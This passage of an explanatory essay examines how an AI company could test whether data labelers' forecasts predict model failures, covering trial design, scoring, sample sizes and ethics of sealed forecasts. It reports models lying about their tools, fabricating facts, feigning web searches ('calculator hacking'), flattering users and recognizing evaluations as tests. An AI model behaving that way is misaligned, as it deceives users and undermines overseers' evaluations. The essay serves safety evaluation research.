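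Congress is also considering three broader bills on advanced AI. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so workers could keep any better protection their state gives them.

#### Protection by contract

Most of the forecasts a company would want from labelers fall outside all of these rules. A labeler who says there is a 40% chance that an audit will find too much flattery is not reporting a crime or a catastrophe, so she needs a promise from the company instead. The AI company could add a clause to its agreement with the contractor that forbids both of them from dismissing anyone, reassigning them or cutting their pay because of a forecast, and that lets labelers enforce the clause themselves. The contractor may charge more for accepting it. Labelers should receive a copy of the clause before they answer the first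 question.

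## Testing whether the forecasts add anything

Labelers may tell a company nothing it doesn't already know, even if they feel safe enough to be candid. To find out, the company has to compare their forecasts with all the other evidence it has before a release. OpenAI has run such a comparison for a method that uses no labelers, in which a new model responds to old conversations. That test is a useful template for a trial of labelers, whose forecasts would have to improve on OpenAI's method, among others.

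### Why remembered warnings mislead

After the GPT-4o rollback in 2025, OpenAI wrote that its testers' impressions had been "hinting at something important". If the update had gone well, probably nobody would have mentioned those impressions again. When a failure comes without a warning, people remember the failure but seldom remember that the labelers missed it.

Imagine two companies that have each made 100 releases, ten of which failed.

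| | Company A: failed | Company A: succeeded | Company B: failed | Company B: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 6 | 14 | 6 | 54 |
| No warning | 4 | 76 | 4 | 36 |

Both companies can cite six failures that labelers predicted. At company A, labelers warned before 60% of the failures and 16% of the successes, so their warnings were informative. At company B, they warned before 60% of both, so their warnings didn't help distinguish failures from successes. A company can tell which case it is in only if it collects a forecast before every release and records every outcome.

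### The steps of a trial

The company first registers its questions, its scoring rule and the alternatives it will compare labelers' forecasts with. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They publicly registered their hypotheses, their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the period in which they would measure outcomes, 7 to 21 days after release. A company that wants to keep an unreleased model secret could instead leave its registration with an outside organization.

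Registering forecasts makes mistakes easier to see, though it doesn't prevent them. Williams and colleagues improved their method after GPT-5.4 came out and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had recorded the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268, an error that had made their method look better. Because they had registered each version, they could publish the results from both before and after the correction.

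Next, the company collects forecasts from labelers and from every rival source, on the same questions and by the same deadline. If engineers answer after seeing the A/B test results and labelers answer before, the engineers have an unfair advantage. The company could question labelers twice, once before the A/B test and once the day before release. An early forecast might be useful even if it is no more accurate than the A/B test, because the company would get it before any users had tried the model.

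The independent collector then seals the forecasts so that neither the managers nor the judge can see them. A judge who knew that labelers expected flattery might count borderline replies as flattery. For the same reason, the people who grade conversations for the audit should receive replies from the old and new versions mixed together, with nothing to show which version wrote each one.

After the audit, the company scores the forecasts, for example with the Brier score. It should then combine the rival forecasts into one, add the labelers' forecasts, and check whether the score improves. Comparing the labelers with each rival isn't enough, because a less accurate forecast can still be useful if it contains different information. Ford, for example, got its best sales forecasts by combining those of a prediction market with those of its experts.

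Suppose the rival forecasts together give a 20% risk of failure on each of 100 questions, and 20 of them end in failure. Their Brier score is then 0.16. Labelers were worried about 40 of the questions, and 14 of those ended in failure. They were calm about the other 60, and six of those ended in failure. A combined forecast of 35% for the first group and 10% for the second would score 0.145, about 9% better. If the failure rate had been 20% in both groups, the labelers' judgments would have added nothing to the forecast.

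The company must choose the weights using earlier releases and test them on later ones. Otherwise almost any extra forecast, even random numbers, will appear to help, because the company can adjust the forecast's weight to fit results it already knows.

### The rivals

| Rival | How to turn it into a forecast | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Use the share of past releases that failed the same audit | Anything unusual about this version |
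| Offline evaluations | Check how past scores related to past audits | Ordinary requests unlike the test prompts |
| A/B test | Check how past users' reactions related to past audits | Faults that users enjoy |
| Automated graders | Have a model grade the new version's replies to realistic requests | Faults that the grader doesn't recognize |
| Development team | Ask each member privately for a probability | Faults in work that the team is proud of |

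The base rate is hard to beat when most versions behave much like the last one. The development team's forecasts need the same privacy and scoring as the labelers'. At Google, project members bet too optimistically on their own projects, and an engineer whose manager reads her forecast has even more reason to sound optimistic.

When an automated grader's forecasts are compared with labelers' forecasts, that grader shouldn't be the only judge of what happened after release. Williams and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade replies before and after release. They had validated their graders, but if a grader missed some kind of flattery, the measured rate would be low both times and the forecast would look excellent. Labelers who correctly expected more flattery would score badly. People should therefore grade at least a random sample of the conversations.

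### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted how often the new replies showed each kind of misbehavior, and the researchers used that rate as the forecast. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

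Simulating deployment has an important advantage over many offline evaluations, because the model is less likely to recognize that it is being tested, and recognizing a test may change its behavior. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it classified at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that it classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

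The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search for information.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
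| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would become rarer, when it became three times as common. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI reports that the median forecast across all the releases it studied was off by a factor of 1.5.

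Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing evaluations, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the existing evaluations did so in seven (54%). However, nine of the 13 cases came from earlier releases, for which the researchers made the predictions retrospectively. Three of the existing evaluations' six misses were ties in which both models scored zero.

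The comparison also leaves out behaviors whose rates barely changed, and nobody knows before a release which ones those will be. When the researchers scored all 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, the simulation did slightly worse on average than the simplest alternative, a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, though it was closer for 11 of the 20. The average depended heavily on a few common behaviors. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools, which it forecast well, would have put it much further behind.

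Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. When the researchers removed the effect of those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the suspected main problem, so the simulation may be harder for labelers to outperform in future.

Simulating agents is harder because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other things that change. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses for tests on its employees' coding tasks. When that model could consult the original code and past responses, an automated judge could no longer reliably tell simulated work from real work. OpenAI used more than 54,000 of these internal tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior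 as its predecessor. To score that result as a forecast, OpenAI would have to compare it with the flags from real use.

Outsiders can run a weaker version with public chat data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the resulting forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for misbehavior related to agents' work as for other kinds, probably because most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. A university could compare labelers' forecasts with forecasts made this way, though it would still need the company to disclose what happened after release.

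#### Forecasts of rare behavior

Replaying conversations doesn't work well for very rare faults. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Several research groups have developed statistical methods for rarer behavior.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of several hundred test requests was to produce a harmful answer, then used the ten riskiest to project how high the risk would go among many more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But they simulated deployment using requests from the same source as the test requests. The method doesn't account for new kinds of requests that real users may invent.

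Another method starts from a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe copy of a model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correcting mathematically for the difference. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

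In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) searched step by step for requests that made models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They could estimate the probability of such answers with as few as 200 tests, but only for artificial prompts assembled from another model's vocabulary. They warn that their figures are not estimates of how often the behavior would occur in real use.

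#### What labelers could still add

Labelers are unlikely to improve on these methods for very rare faults, because they read too few answers. They have a better chance with common faults that nobody has told the graders to look for. The 20 behaviors in OpenAI's test included encouraging delusions and emotional dependence, but not ordinary flattery. OpenAI also used an automated search for new kinds of misbehavior, which would have found one fairly common fault, calculator hacking, before the release of GPT-5.1. A trial could count the real faults that only labelers named and those that only the automated search found.

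Labelers may also know about uses that the simulation left out. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files from their ChatGPT data. A lawyer who rates a model's work on uploaded contracts sees problems that can't appear in those data. Old conversations also contain little information about a feature that users don't have yet, but people who check agents' work may already be testing it.

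It's less certain that labelers can add anything to forecasts about long conversations. The simulation replaced only one reply in each conversation, so it couldn't show how a user would react to the new model over several weeks. But most labelers don't see that either, and in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts.

The company could also combine the two methods by giving some labelers a random sample of the simulated replies before they forecast. If those labelers forecast more accurately than colleagues who relied only on their own work, the company would know that labelers' forecasts had been limited partly by which replies they could see.

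### How many releases a trial needs

Suppose labelers really do warn before 60% of failures, and the company wants to estimate this detection rate to within 20 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula is:

failures needed = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the detection rate and *d* is the margin of error. The formula gives 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.04, or just over 23, so the company needs 24 failures. If 10% of releases fail, it needs about 240 releases, which would take 48 years at five a year. Even then, the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. For a margin of 10 points, the company would need 93 failures and 930 releases.

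The false alarm rate is much easier to estimate because successes are common. If labelers gave warnings before 15% of successes, the 216 successes among 240 releases would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 5 percentage points.

The company can learn faster by asking many questions about each release. It might ask about four behaviors in each of five languages, or 20 questions in total. If the model fails in 10% of these cases, the company would see an average of two failures per release, or 24 after 12 releases.

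But those 24 failures would be less informative than 24 from separate releases. If a model flatters people in English, it will probably flatter them in Spanish too, and labelers who miss the fault in one language may miss it in all five. If failures always come in groups of five, one for each language, the number needed is 24 × (1 + 4*r*), where *r* is the correlation between detecting one failure in a group and detecting another.

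| Correlation within a group | Failures needed | Releases needed | Years at five releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 36 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 12 |

Asking about different behaviors will usually help more than asking about the same behavior in more languages. But the same labelers answer all the questions about a release after reading the same version's replies, so even their answers to unrelated questions aren't fully independent. So when the company tests its combined forecast, it should set aside whole releases rather than individual questions. Williams and colleagues treated their 20 behaviors as separate results, although one technical mismatch could have affected several of them. It is safer to read their GPT-5.4 findings as a detailed study of one release than as 20 independent tests.

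Having labelers forecast percentages would also help. On a yes-or-no question about whether flattery will exceed 2%, results of 0.1% and 1.9% count the same. With forecasts of the rate itself, the company learns something from every audit, even those that find no failure. It should run each audit the same length of time after release, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next.

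Several companies could also pool their results if they used the same definitions and grading rules. Three companies with five releases a year each would together collect results from 15 releases a year, though labelers at one company might be much better informed than those at another.

### When a warning changes the outcome

A good warning may prevent the failure it predicts and then look wrong, as may have happened with some of the Mayo Clinic nurses' warnings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with computer models that predict a drop in blood pressure. If doctors treat the patient in time, the predicted risk seems too high.

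The same could happen with labelers. Suppose ten of 100 releases would fail if nobody intervened. Labelers warn about 20 releases, including six of those ten, and engineers repair five of the six in time. The company's records will then show one failure among the 20 releases with a warning and four among the 80 without one, which is 5% in each group. The warnings will look useless even though they helped engineers prevent half of the failures.

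Such records could also mislead labelers. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that an updated risk score will underestimate the danger if researchers use data from patients whom doctors treated because of the old score. A labeler who sees that no failures followed her last three warnings may likewise stop worrying about a sign that was worth reporting.

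Some warnings can cause the outcome they predict. A warning that managers will roll back a model may lead them to watch it more closely and withdraw it sooner. Other warnings leave no outcome to check. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* discusses patients with brain damage whose doctors withdraw life support because tests predict a poor recovery. Researchers then have trouble telling which predictions were wrong. Similarly, since OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can observe how it would have behaved with the public.

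The company can deal with this problem in at least three ways.

| Remedy | What the company learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecasts on minor updates | How accurate labelers are when nobody acts on their forecasts | Users meet faults that labelers foresaw |
| Randomized disclosure | Accuracy, and whether warnings prevent failures | It takes a very large number of releases |
| Scoring the fault before the fix | Whether the version that worried labelers really had the fault | The test may not match real use |

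The simplest remedy is to seal the forecasts until after the audit. Doing this only for minor updates should limit the harm, but a company can misjudge which updates are minor. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be "fairly subtle", and later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

With randomized disclosure, a coin toss decides whether managers see the forecasts for a release. The company can measure the forecasts' accuracy on the releases where managers didn't see them, then check whether the other releases had fewer failures. Even if disclosure cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%, the company would need about 430 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could randomize by topic instead, so that managers saw, for example, the forecasts about medical answers but not those about legal ones. That would provide more data, but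 fixing the medical answers might change the legal ones too.

To measure a fault that they plan to fix, engineers would keep a copy of the version that worried labelers. They could then repair the model straight away, without exposing any users to the fault. The copy would answer several thousand replayed conversations, and graders who hadn't seen the forecasts would count the faults. The company should run the same test on versions that nobody warned about, or it will have no comparable record of the faults that labelers missed. This is probably the best method for any fault that replayed conversations can reveal.

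#### Whether to withhold a warning

The first two remedies mean withholding a warning from people who could act on it. Medical researchers have considered this problem because they sometimes need a "holdout set", a group of patients whose doctors don't receive a risk score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding the score from a small group for a while can be the more ethical choice, because the score may otherwise become less accurate for everyone.

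Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, think that whether a risk score can ethically be withheld from some patients depends on how severe and immediate the harm could be. They compare a Scottish score that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year with an American one that estimates the risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Withholding the Scottish score may be acceptable, because doctors have other information and time to act. Withholding the sepsis score could lead to a patient's death, and they consider it indefensible even if patients consent.

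By the same reasoning, a company could seal a forecast that its chatbot will refuse too many harmless requests, but not a forecast that the chatbot will recommend fatal doses. Sealing forecasts is also much easier to justify in the company's first trial, when nobody knows whether they are useful, than after a trial has shown that they prevent harm.

Consent is also difficult, because users don't normally know that labelers have made forecasts about a model, let alone that managers haven't read them. The company could run the trial only with volunteers, but Chislett and colleagues point out that volunteers are seldom representative.

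A trial with sealed forecasts therefore needs a rule for unsealing some of them early. The collector could read every forecast as it arrives and tell the company at once if one describes a specific fault that could seriously hurt people. The company would register this rule in advance, test a copy of the faulty version, and report those results separately from the results for forecasts that stayed sealed.
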